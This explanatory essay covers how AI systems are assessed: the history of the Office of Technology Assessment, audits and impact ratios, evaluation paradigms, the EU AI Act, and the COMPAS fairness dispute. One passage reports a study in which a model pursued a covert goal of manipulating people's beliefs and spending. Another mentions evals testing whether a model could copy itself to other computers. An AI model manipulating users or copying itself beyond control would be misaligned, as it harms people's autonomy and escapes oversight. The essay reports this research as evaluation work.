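# Why the assessment of AI is contested, and how the disagreement shapes assessment tools

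## What is technology assessment, and how is it applied to AI?

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's present and possible consequences to inform decisions about it. It began as a service to legislators in the United States in the early 1970s, and European parliaments later set up their own offices. People who judge AI systems today do much the same work, though most call it evaluation, auditing, impact assessment or assurance.

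In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (1972), the U.S. Congress sought assessments mainly for decisions in which the federal government might support, manage or regulate an application of technology. Assessors were to identify existing or probable impacts, trace their causes where possible, look for other technical methods or programmes that would serve the same goal, and compare the impacts of these alternatives. They also had to point out where the research was too thin to support an estimate. The comparison matters because a legislator can learn little from a list of one option's harms without a similar list for the alternative. Congress intended the results to be only "one factor" in its deliberations.

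Organisations face the same decision on a smaller scale. *Knowledge Capture for the Design of a Technology Assessment Tool* (Oliveira and Dalkir, 2022) discusses firms that adopt AI products. In their view, technology assessment includes asking whether a product suits a particular need and fits the organisation's policies, how it affects people and other systems, and how it compares with a competing product.

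### From expert advice to public participation

Before 1972 Congress had few technical experts of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often took advice on a programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. Congress authorised the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972, with the voting seats on its board split equally between the two parties. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research department, quotes Bartlett's complaint among the reasons for creating the office. Over two decades the OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects including energy, health care and national security. Its assessments informed debate but did not recommend specific policies.

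A full assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) generally took 18 months or longer, and some arrived after Congress had already decided the matter. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, during a wider drive to shrink the government. The main argument for the cut was that other agencies duplicated OTA's work. The office closed on 29 September that year, according to its farewell note, *The OTA Legacy*. Congress never repealed OTA's statute, so the office still exists in law, without staff or funds. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, took over part of the job and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to bring OTA back. The latest attempt is a bipartisan bill from the autumn of 2026, and this time AI is a main reason, as Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’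 tech expertise office is underway*.

European parliaments took up technology assessment and organised it in different ways. In France and Finland, members of parliament do the assessments themselves. Germany and the United Kingdom have offices that do them for parliament, and in the Netherlands an institute outside parliament does them.

Who took part in assessment changed too. *Making the invisible visible* (Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden, 2019) describes how assessment began as neutral scientific advice to policymakers and later became, in countries such as Denmark and the Netherlands, a continuing dialogue with a wider set of participants. Environmentalists, feminists, anti-nuclear campaigners and patients' groups had been demanding a say in decisions that affected them. One new format was the consensus conference, in which a panel of lay citizens questions experts and then writes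 a joint statement. OTA had consulted organised interest groups, and one former staff member called the charge that it lacked citizen participation "outrageous". Critics replied that it had never developed a way to draw on the informed views of ordinary people.

Some advocates of participation expect it to produce better technology or better policy, which is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. Others hold that including people is an end in itself, a view that no data about outcomes could refute.

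### The dispute over neutrality

Congress had asked OTA for "competent, unbiased information", but critics soon said that it was not providing this. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that OTA's studies matched the opinions of Senator Ted Kennedy. The fiercest dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of OTA of putting discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis, though it also praised the office's quality controls. Experts from the missile-defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the technical accuracy of OTA's report on the shield. Three analysts whom OTA's director chose as reviewers commended the report, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to the project. Representative Rush Holt was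 still defending the report in 2016, saying that it had been clear to OTA that the technology would not work as claimed and that OTA had said so.

That dispute was about whether one report was accurate and honest, and engineers can in principle find out whether a missile shield works. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center that the Congressional Research Service quotes, raised an objection that would apply even to a report without errors. Before any analysis starts, somebody has to decide which effects are relevant and which criteria to judge them by, and those decisions rest partly on values. For example, an analyst who calculates how many missiles a shield would stop, but leaves out its effect on arms-control talks, has already treated that effect as irrelevant.

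Lucivero and colleagues make a similar criticism of the profession's own ideal, which is that assessors should be independent of outside interests, free of prejudice, and impartial between value standpoints. Impartiality is hard to combine with evaluation, because calling a consequence good or bad means applying a standard, and therefore taking a position. An assessor who describes many positions without preferring one has not yet evaluated anything.

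Inviting citizens does not remove the difficulty, because organisers still choose whom to invite and what to discuss. Lucivero and colleagues report that start-up firms and regulation dominated the conversation in some stakeholder workshops. Lay participants elsewhere talked about what a good life requires, but their discussions rarely led to plans for action. Organisers also tended to consult citizens about values without asking them to question how experts had selected and presented the facts. Technology developers dismissed worries that nobody could quantify, such as whether a food is "natural", as soft impacts that did not merit attention. In each case someone chose which consequences mattered, usually without presenting the choice as a value judgement.

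This argument implies that a report cannot tell a government which option is best without taking a view of what "best" means. Findings within a chosen frame can still be right or wrong, and an outsider's study can still deserve more trust than a seller's. The argument is also consistent with Representative Sean Casten's defence of OTA, that politicians should not start by arguing about the laws of thermodynamics. Lucivero and colleagues want practitioners to make their values visible and open to challenge, but do not say whether an assessor should then argue for a position or only set out the positions that others hold.

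### The instruments used on AI

In an invented but ordinary case, a vendor sells software that reads job applications and scores every applicant, and an employer interviews those above a cut-off. The *model* is the trained component that produces the score. The *system* is the model plus the cut-off, the recruiter, the screen the recruiter looks at, and the setting in which people apply. An assessor could approach this tool in several ways.

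| Instrument | Usual meaning | Use on the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems | Run rival products on the same 1,000 old applications and count how often each agrees with a panel of recruiters |
| Evaluation | Measurement of a system's behaviour or effects against stated criteria | Change only the name on an application and see whether the score moves |
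| Impact assessment | A structured judgement of how a system may affect people and society, usually before use | Ask applicants, recruiters and disability groups what could go wrong, then plan remedies |
| Audit | A check of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated requirements | Calculate the figures that a law prescribes, or inspect the records that the vendor must keep |
| Assurance | Checks and evidence that give other people grounds to rely on claims about a system | Confirm for the employer that the vendor's tests took place and apply to the version on sale |

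The audit is the easiest form of assessment to illustrate, because at least one law specifies the calculation. New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first regulations to require independent audits of hiring algorithms, as Bogen (2025) notes in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights organisation. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the selection rate for one demographic group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US employment discrimination tests generally flag ratios below 0.8, so this result would call for a closer look. But if only ten men and ten women had applied, those rates would mean that four men and three women passed, and one more successful woman would have raised the ratio to 1. Legal challenges generally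 also require tests of statistical significance, because a difference in so small a sample could easily be due to chance.

Impact assessments have no comparable formula. In *AI assurance?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed the methods in use and found no standard process or common vocabulary, but it did find five recurring components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them, and communicating the results. The ranking depends heavily on who does it. The vendor of the hiring tool may rank a lawsuit first, while an applicant with a two-year career gap because of illness may fear that no human will read the application. The institute calls this step subjective and treats "a risk to who?" as one of the most important questions in any evaluation of risk.

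The table separates these terms more clearly than people do in practice. Bogen observes that people often use auditing, impact assessment, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to expose its faults) interchangeably. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute's own survey defines an algorithmic audit as external scrutiny that usually comes after a system is in use, yet it also covers a Google framework for "internal algorithmic auditing" that product teams complete before launch. The survey's definition also says that impact assessments tend to come early, but many of the published human rights impact assessments of AI products date from after the products' release.

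Imprecise terms can lead an organisation to commission the wrong assessment. A company that wants to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of red-teamers who are free to explore. If it wants to know whether a particular safeguard holds, it may do better with specialists and a strict protocol. A request for "a red-teaming exercise" could mean either. Bogen proposes choosing the goal before the method. The goal may be to understand a system, to judge whether it or its safeguards are adequate, to inform other people about it, or to change somebody's conduct.

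That goal should determine the breadth of the inquiry. Open-ended interviews with rejected applicants might reveal a problem no one had thought to measure, but the vendor could dismiss them as unrigorous, and a reluctant assessor could steer them away from awkward subjects. A single defined figure is easier to compare and harder to ignore, but it does not measure any harm outside its definition.

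### Constructs and construct validity

Fairness, reasoning ability and suitability for a job are *constructs*, abstract qualities that a test's designers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. To build a test, the designers have to translate an ambiguous concept into something measurable. This step is called *operationalization*, and it can go wrong in many ways.

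The impact ratio measures fairness by how similar selection rates are across groups. Suppose the hiring tool passes 30% of men and 30% of women, but ranks the men by experience and the women more or less at random. The ratio is a perfect 1, but few people would call the procedure fair. The ratio also doesn't account for people the job advertisement never reached, or for a group whose membership nobody recorded.

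The vendor's score has the same weakness. It is supposed to measure suitability, but if the vendor trained the model to reproduce past recruiters' choices, it may measure resemblance to the people those recruiters liked. An employer could check this by hiring some low-scoring applicants along with the high-scoring ones and seeing whether the score predicts how well they do. The employer would need to define doing well, which is another construct.

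An auditor can calculate a ratio to three decimal places and get the same answer every time, yet still measure fairness badly. Bogen warns that thresholds such as 0.8 can create artificial confidence, and that a metric can lose its meaning once developers optimise for it. Experts can disagree even about how to answer a narrowly defined question. The lending company Upstart and the monitor examining its fair-lending record tried to determine whether an equally accurate model with less disparate impact was available. They could not agree on the proper method because they disagreed about how to account for statistical uncertainty.

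Yet a narrow measure can expose a defect worth fixing even when it misses most of a construct. Gender Shades, a study of commercial software that classifies faces by gender, compared error rates across combinations of gender and skin tone. The researchers' concerns about facial analysis went well beyond those error rates, but they credit the defined metric with leading three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially.

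The old argument about neutrality also applies here. An assessor who defines fairness by selection rates, rather than by error rates or applicants' chances of appeal, has taken a position on what fairness requires, even if the published result is only a number.

Before anyone tests the hiring tool, someone has to decide what to evaluate, when to do it, and who should do it. Oliveira and Dalkir saw only the beginnings of a consensus on these matters for AI in general. An assessor could evaluate the accuracy of the score, the selection rates, or the effect on people who give up applying. The timing is difficult because before the sale, the vendor can still change the design but nobody knows how recruiters will use it, while a year later the evidence exists but the employer has built its hiring around the product. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. The assessor could be the employer,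 a regulator, a body with no stake in the sale, or the vendor, which holds the data.

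## What do different fields want to evaluate in an AI system?

An assessor could evaluate at least four things about the hiring tool. The first is the model's capabilities, such as whether it can tell a qualified applicant from an unqualified one. The second is its tendencies in ordinary use, such as giving lower scores to people who mention a disability. The third is its effect on users, such as recruiters who stop reading applications because the score looks authoritative. The fourth is its effect on society. If most employers in a trade buy the same product, one low score could keep an applicant out of the whole trade, and no single employer would notice.

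Computer scientists, psychologists, security specialists and economists tend to care about different items on this list, and most of them call their work evaluation.

### From capabilities to effects on society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, divides safety evaluation into three layers, and several later proposals build on this scheme. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

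Their main example is misinformation. A capability test can count how often a model produces false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output as synthetic, so testing this requires an experiment with people. Whether false statements erode trust in the news also depends on factors such as whether a country has institutions that check facts. A model with a high error rate could therefore do little damage among sceptical readers, while a more accurate one misleads people who have stopped checking. Evaluators can work on all the layers at once. An economist, for example, can study the effects of a comparable older technology before a new model exists.

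In practice, most evaluators have focused on capabilities. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) found more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023 for their review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. Fewer than 6% considered how people interact with the system and fewer than 10% considered its wider context, according to Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), who cite the review in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*. Rauh and colleagues suspect that limited access is part of the reason. Outsiders can send questions to a commercial model through its public interface but usually can't inspect its training data or filters. Companies also focus on capability results when they announce a new model.

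The 2023 scheme puts what a model can do and what it tends to do in the same layer. More recent work separates them, because they relate to success differently. More capability helps with a task, or at least does no harm, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. An investment assistant that refuses every risk is about as much use as a reckless one. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned this difference into a mathematical model. They started from item response theory, a statistical approach from psychological testing, which gives the chance that a test-taker of ability θ succeeds on a question of difficulty *b*:

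$$P=\sigma(a(\theta-b)),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The number *a* sets how sharply the chance rises. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and it climbs towards 1 as ability grows. For a tendency, the researchers gave each question a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and multiplied two such curves:

$$P=A\,\sigma(a(\theta-l))\,\sigma(a(u-\theta))$$

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the window. The slope *a* is steeper for narrower windows, which keeps the chance of success near one half at both limits. With a window from −2 to 4 and a starting slope of 1, a model at the midpoint succeeds every time, a model at −2 about half the time, and a model at −4 about 6% of the time. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that no amount of the tendency is too much, the formula reduces to the one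 for ability.

The width of the window depends on the task. Suppose a model has a slight preference for red and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, the preference may make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

The researchers then pushed models from six families towards and away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. Their estimates from one set of questions predicted the models' behaviour on other tasks, and combining tendencies with capabilities predicted it better than either did alone. But the researchers wrote easy multiple-choice questions so that ability would not affect the answers, and another language model set the windows. The experiment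 is good evidence that evaluators can measure a tendency separately from capability, but weaker evidence about a tendency such as deception, which a model might show rarely or only when the stakes are real.

Measuring how an AI system behaves does not show how that behaviour affects people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied both in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one view, while a control group read one-sided information cards. All participants then rated the belief again and decided whether to act on it, in one task by committing money. The researchers told the model to use specific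 manipulative techniques in one condition, and in another gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive.

The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, and the results differed between subjects and between countries. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a developer cannot infer the effect on users by counting those techniques before release. Akbulut and colleagues also regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, so a lack of effect on users would not show that the model was harmless. One weakness is that they count every change of mind as a success, though some participants may have changed theirs because the model gave them a good argument.

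Tools with "impact" in their names may not measure effects on people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 809 metrics related to psychological, physical and social wellbeing. The models held 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and a language model judged the models' behaviour. They showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Experts who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with the judge. Because every user was simulated, the scores describe how models behave in situations that experts consider important for wellbeing, not what happens to anyone's wellbeing. The researchers want evaluators eventually to relate this behaviour to validated human outcomes.

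*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes measuring the user's own progress. The paper examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and found systems that did well on standard benchmarks but fell short in practice. It defines utility as the change in a person's capability after sustained interaction with a system in a particular setting. For a tutoring system, that could mean testing the pupil some weeks later, perhaps without the tutor, because a test of the system's single answers would miss the learning. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* makes a parallel argument about harms that arise only through long engagement with a system that acts as a social companion, and such a test would miss these too.

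Effects on society are the hardest to assess. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts effects by their distance from the system's output. The output is a first-order effect, longer-term consequences of deployment are second-order, and broader changes in society are third-order. The paper assigns benchmarks to first-order effects only. To learn whether AI assistants improve the quality of work, or how they will change whole categories of employment, it turns to programme evaluation, the study of whether an intervention works in the real world. Among the things to look for, *CIRCLE* (2026) lists changes in workflow, in who has the authority to decide, and in whether people keep their skills.

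These schemes don't line up exactly with the three layers of 2023. A recruiter's loss of judgement over five years counts as human interaction in the DeepMind scheme, because it happens to a user, and as a second-order effect for Schwartz and colleagues, because it takes time. Under either label, an evaluation can miss the effect altogether if it is small for each person and other causes contribute. Weidinger and colleagues point to the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which was hard to trace even in hindsight.

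### Six paradigms in the research literature

Disagreement about what to evaluate partly follows disciplinary lines. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and codes each on eleven dimensions. Three concern the evaluators' goals: what they wanted to know about (performance, fairness, safety, robustness, other behaviour or cost), whether they reported averages or extremes, and whether they tested a whole system, a component or an algorithm. Five concern method: whether they reported raw observations or inferred an underlying construct, where the tasks came from, whether the tasks changed during testing, what they compared the answers with, and whether the system had to pick an answer or generate one. The last three concern the evaluators themselves: whether they were researchers, companies deploying a system or regulators, which discipline they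 came from, and whether they wanted to compare systems, understand them or give assurance about them.

They used this coding to identify six paradigms, which are groups of studies with similar goals, methods and assumptions. The last column of the table shows how each paradigm applies to the hiring tool.

| Paradigm | Papers | Share | Typical discipline | A question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
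| Benchmarking | 72 | 57% | None stands out | Which of five products agrees most often with a panel of recruiters? |
| Exploratory | 18 | 14% | AI, psychology and cognitive science | Does the model overlook qualifications on the second page? |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | 12% | Psychology and cognitive science | How well does it infer skills as the clues get fainter? |
| Evals | 13 | 10% | Security and biology | Can an applicant force a top score with hidden text? |
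| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 10 | 7.9% | Control theory | How far can a bad scan move the score? |
| Real-world impact | 4 | 3.2% | Social sciences | Do recruiters hire better people with it than without it? |

Benchmarkers keep the test constant so that any difference in the results must come from the systems. They usually rely on an average score against known correct answers, as in ImageNet, a test of image recognition. This makes it easy to compare systems and follow progress. But it also ties the result to one particular mix of questions, which may leak into the training data or become what developers optimise for.

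Exploratory researchers care less about a model's score than about its pattern of successes and failures, which they use as evidence of how the model works. They begin with a hunch and design tasks that would rule out other explanations, much as a psychologist does with an animal or a child. Work of this kind identified the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail to conclude that B is A. But each study tests a narrow idea with a few custom tasks, so even many such studies may not add up to a general account of the model.

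Construct-oriented work comes mostly from people trained in psychology or cognitive science. They treat answers as evidence of an underlying ability and estimate its level, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues later did for tendencies. A good estimate should predict performance on tasks outside the test, which a raw benchmark score often doesn't. But the approach requires careful modelling and depends on theories of the human mind that may fit a language model badly.

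"Evals" is short for evaluations, but here it means safety testing, often by red-teaming. A single serious failure counts as evidence, whatever the model's average performance. Some evals test whether a model could copy itself to other computers. Developers can act on the results because they can train away a concrete failure. When testers find nothing, it is unclear what to conclude, because models can react to small changes of wording and another team might have succeeded the next day.

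Engineers in the verification and validation tradition want guarantees. They define in advance what a system, such as a self-driving car, must do and try to establish a bound on its worst performance. A proven bound is stronger evidence than a good average or a red-team exercise that finds no failures. But to prove one, engineers need a detailed understanding of how the system works, which they usually lack for large language models.

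Researchers who study real-world impact use controlled trials, a method taken from medicine and the social sciences. They treat the AI system as an intervention and compare people who have it with people who don't, or compare its work with human work. In one study from the survey, human reviewers judged research ideas from a language model to be more novel than human ones but less feasible. Such studies come closest to measuring what a buyer wants to know. However, they are slow and raise ethical and logistical problems, and the developer may have already replaced the model by the time the results appear.

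The counts add up to 132, while the percentages imply about 126 papers, because a few papers belong to more than one paradigm. Burden and colleagues deliberately chose papers that differed from one another, so the shares are not a census of the field. They left out studies of how people react to or think about AI systems, which may make research on users look rarer than it is, and they acknowledge that benchmarking may be overrepresented. A difference such as that between 10% and 12% therefore means very little. The scarcity of impact studies is more credible, because Rauh and colleagues found a similar gap in a systematic search of safety evaluations.

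### What "capability evaluation" means, and to whom

Some of these differences are hard to notice because different groups use the same terms. As Burden and colleagues point out, developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while an organisation that might adopt it wants to know whether it can automate a particular task. Suppose the hiring vendor built its product on a large general-purpose model, and the model's developer reports reassuring results from its capability evaluations. The employer may take this to mean that the model is good at sifting applications, when the developer may have meant that it could not give useful help with a weapon. Both would be using the phrase correctly, but a jump in capability that is good news for the buyer may be a reason for the safety tester to delay the release.

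Attempts to clarify the term have not produced a single meaning. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, use it for tests of what a system can and cannot do, and exclude studies of its effects after deployment. They also mention another definition that includes unplanned and dangerous capabilities. The capability layer in the DeepMind scheme is wider still, since it includes the training data and the energy a model uses. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see evaluation as a problem of social science measurement, in which people should be able to dispute both a concept and the instrument used to measure it. In their view, this lets people with other kinds of expertise join the debate about the concept.

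The EU's AI Act contains a similar ambiguity, with legal consequences. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as consolidated in July 2026, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which are "evaluated" using suitable technical methods such as benchmarks. Here evaluation means measuring how capable a model is to determine its legal class. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, so a model can enter the class before anyone has tested its behaviour. The European Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk.

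Once a model is in that class, Article 55 requires its provider to "perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing, "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks" (text as given in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). Here, evaluation means looking for what could go wrong. A separate clause requires the provider to assess risks from the model's development, sale and use across the Union.

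A tool that suits Article 51 may be useless for Article 55. The European Commission's research centre has published a method for Article 51 in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The analyst reduces results from many benchmarks to a compact measure of general capability, using principal components analysis to find the few dimensions along which the scores vary together. That could help an official decide which models belong in the class Article 51 defines. It would not show whether a particular model helps a novice attack a power grid, which is the kind of risk a provider has to look for under Article 55.

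### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Evaluators also disagree about which harms to prioritize. Some prioritize catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, such as large cyberattacks, the spread of knowledge for making biological weapons, or a loss of human control. Others prioritize harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, false medical information and emotional dependence on chatbots. Weidinger and colleagues describe two research communities that grew apart because they disagreed about what counts as knowledge and how soon the harms would occur.

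The argument for putting catastrophic risks first begins with the fact that catastrophes can't be reversed. A company can correct a biased hiring tool after complaints, though too late for some applicants, but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. Evaluators therefore have to find such dangers before they cause harm. They also have to look for the worst a model could do, because its average behaviour is a poor guide to what one determined attacker could do with it. Decisions about release already depend on such tests. Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that "current evaluations are insufficient to underpin high-stakes decisions". It pointed out that companies' safety frameworks and the AI Act sometimes call for evaluations that don't yet exist or are at an early stage. On this argument, if the missing tests guard against the largest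 losses, scarce evaluators should build those first.

People who want evaluation to focus on present harms can cite the history of safety testing. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluation made other products safer because it tracked risks in the real world. After doctors and patients reported cases of heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, American authorities issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Car safety tests first dealt with drivers' errors, then with how well a car protects its occupants, and in Europe they came to include pedestrians and cyclists. In both cases testers learned from reports of actual harm what their methods had missed. Weidinger and colleagues don't dismiss catastrophic risk, and they favour testing before release as well as monitoring afterwards. But the history they describe supports starting with harms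 that already have victims, because evaluators can check whether their tests predict those harms.

Each argument exposes a weakness in the other. Evaluators have no record of catastrophes against which to check a test for catastrophic risk, so a model may pass because it is safe or because the test is poor. They can check some of the steps from model to disaster, but not the whole chain. For instance, they can compare how far novices get with a hazardous task with and without the model. Learning from incidents works when each incident is small enough to survive. The record of harms from today's models may also be a poor guide to models with capabilities nobody has seen in use. How to divide the effort depends on how likely and how near a catastrophe is, and on how much to discount a danger that evaluators can't yet measure well.

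Prioritizing present harms would not by itself produce good tests of them. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of unfair representation and toxic content, the best-covered area in their review, and 23% of them measured bias through associations between binary gender and occupation. Two tests that contributed to this focus, Winogender and Winobias, were created to study how software works out whom a pronoun refers to, and developers later reused them as general tests of social bias. Age, religion, disability and social class received much less attention.

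One reply to the dispute is that a single assessment tool can cover both sides' concerns. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that a risk such as bias or misuse changes form as models become more capable, but the underlying area of concern remains, so evaluators can follow it from present systems to future ones. They also divide evaluation into layers, one of which covers human interaction. A hazardous capability becomes more dangerous if ordinary people can use it, so security specialists need studies of users as much as discrimination researchers do. The two groups' interests already overlap in research on manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues expanded on tests that Google had reported under its Frontier Safety Framework, which deals with severe risks, but they measured ordinary people's decisions about money, health and politics.

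The EU AI Act also takes an inclusive approach. Its definition of systemic risk, as given in *Article 55* of artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy, covers both public security and fundamental rights, but only for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

Covering both takes money and time. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford University, on 30 models in 2022 cost 38,000 US dollars in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised processors for the open ones. The fees would have been higher if two companies had not waived theirs, and HELM involves no experiments on users. The manipulation study needed more than ten thousand people to examine one kind of risk in one model. A team with a fixed budget that adds such a study for every risk will have to make each study shallower or run it less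 often.

A broad assessment also leaves open which concerns should take priority. A form can have one row for help with weapons and another for bad medical advice, but someone still has to decide which result is enough to stop a release. The two results have no common unit. A designer who combines them into a single score decides their priority by choosing the weights, and a reader who sees only the total won't know what those weights are.

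## Why does more evidence not always end the disagreement?

An employer and a rejected applicant may disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair for any of three reasons. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether the tool passes 30% or 38% of women. They may mean different things by "fair", if the employer is thinking of selection rates and the applicant of how often the tool rejects people who could do the job. Or they may agree on the figures and the meaning but disagree about values, because the employer will accept wrongly rejecting some applicants in return for faster hiring and the applicant won't.

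Data can settle the argument about the fact if someone can collect enough of them, but they can't show what "fair" ought to mean. The two people could end that second argument by giving each idea its own name and measuring both. They might then have nothing left to argue about, or they might still disagree about which figure should decide whether the employer keeps the tool, which is a disagreement about values. Evidence bears on values only indirectly, by showing what harm each choice would do and to whom. An employer who learns that the tool rejects half of the qualified applicants with a disability may well change her mind, but she could also accept the figure and keep the tool without making any error of fact.

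Real disputes tend to mix all three, and it can take years to tell them apart. This happened with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, which rates a defendant's risk from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them with criminal records, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, gives the counts and treats any score above 4 as "higher risk", because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies took more interest in medium and high scores.

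| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend (805 of 1,795) as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, giving low scores to 48% of those who reoffended, compared with 28% of black defendants who reoffended. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people.

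Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* analysed the same data and rejected that conclusion. Of the defendants whom COMPAS had rated as higher risk, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended, so the company argued that a high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica accepted in its reply that the score was right about 60% of the time for each group, but objected to how the harm from the other 40% was divided between them.

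Some of the disputed points were factual, and checking resolved them. Northpointe found overlapping time intervals in one of ProPublica's datasets. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded the error, which affected four of 10,985 defendants and did not change the result. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year sample, which inflated the share of people who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it also changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica had criticized.

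The dispute was also partly about the concept of reoffending. Both sides wrote about it, but the records contain arrests and charges. ProPublica cited Canadian researchers who had suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. If police are quicker to arrest black people than white people for the same conduct, some of the white defendants in the bottom row of the table reoffended without being caught. A larger set of arrest records would have the same defect.

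Even with perfect records, the two sides would have kept arguing about which percentage mattered. In The Washington Post (2016), a group of researchers called this "a subtle ethical question".

### Why both sides' figures can be right

Four groups of scholars, working separately, found that no score could have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave a short explanation that uses four quantities, each calculated within one group:

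- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Northpointe relied on this figure.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. ProPublica's main complaint was about this figure.

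In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − *FNR*) of them. Those correct flags make up a fraction *PPV* of all the flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of people who do not reoffend, *N*(1 − *p*), gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels:

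$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any tool and for a human judge who sorts people into two categories. If two groups have the same *PPV* and the same *FNR* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives.

For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 50% and 30%, while both have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40%.

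| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

A lawyer for a client in group A can truthfully tell the court that people in group A who would not reoffend were flagged more than twice as often as their counterparts in group B. The vendor can also truthfully answer that a flagged person in either group has a 60% chance of reoffending. Testing another 100,000 people would only make both statements more precise.

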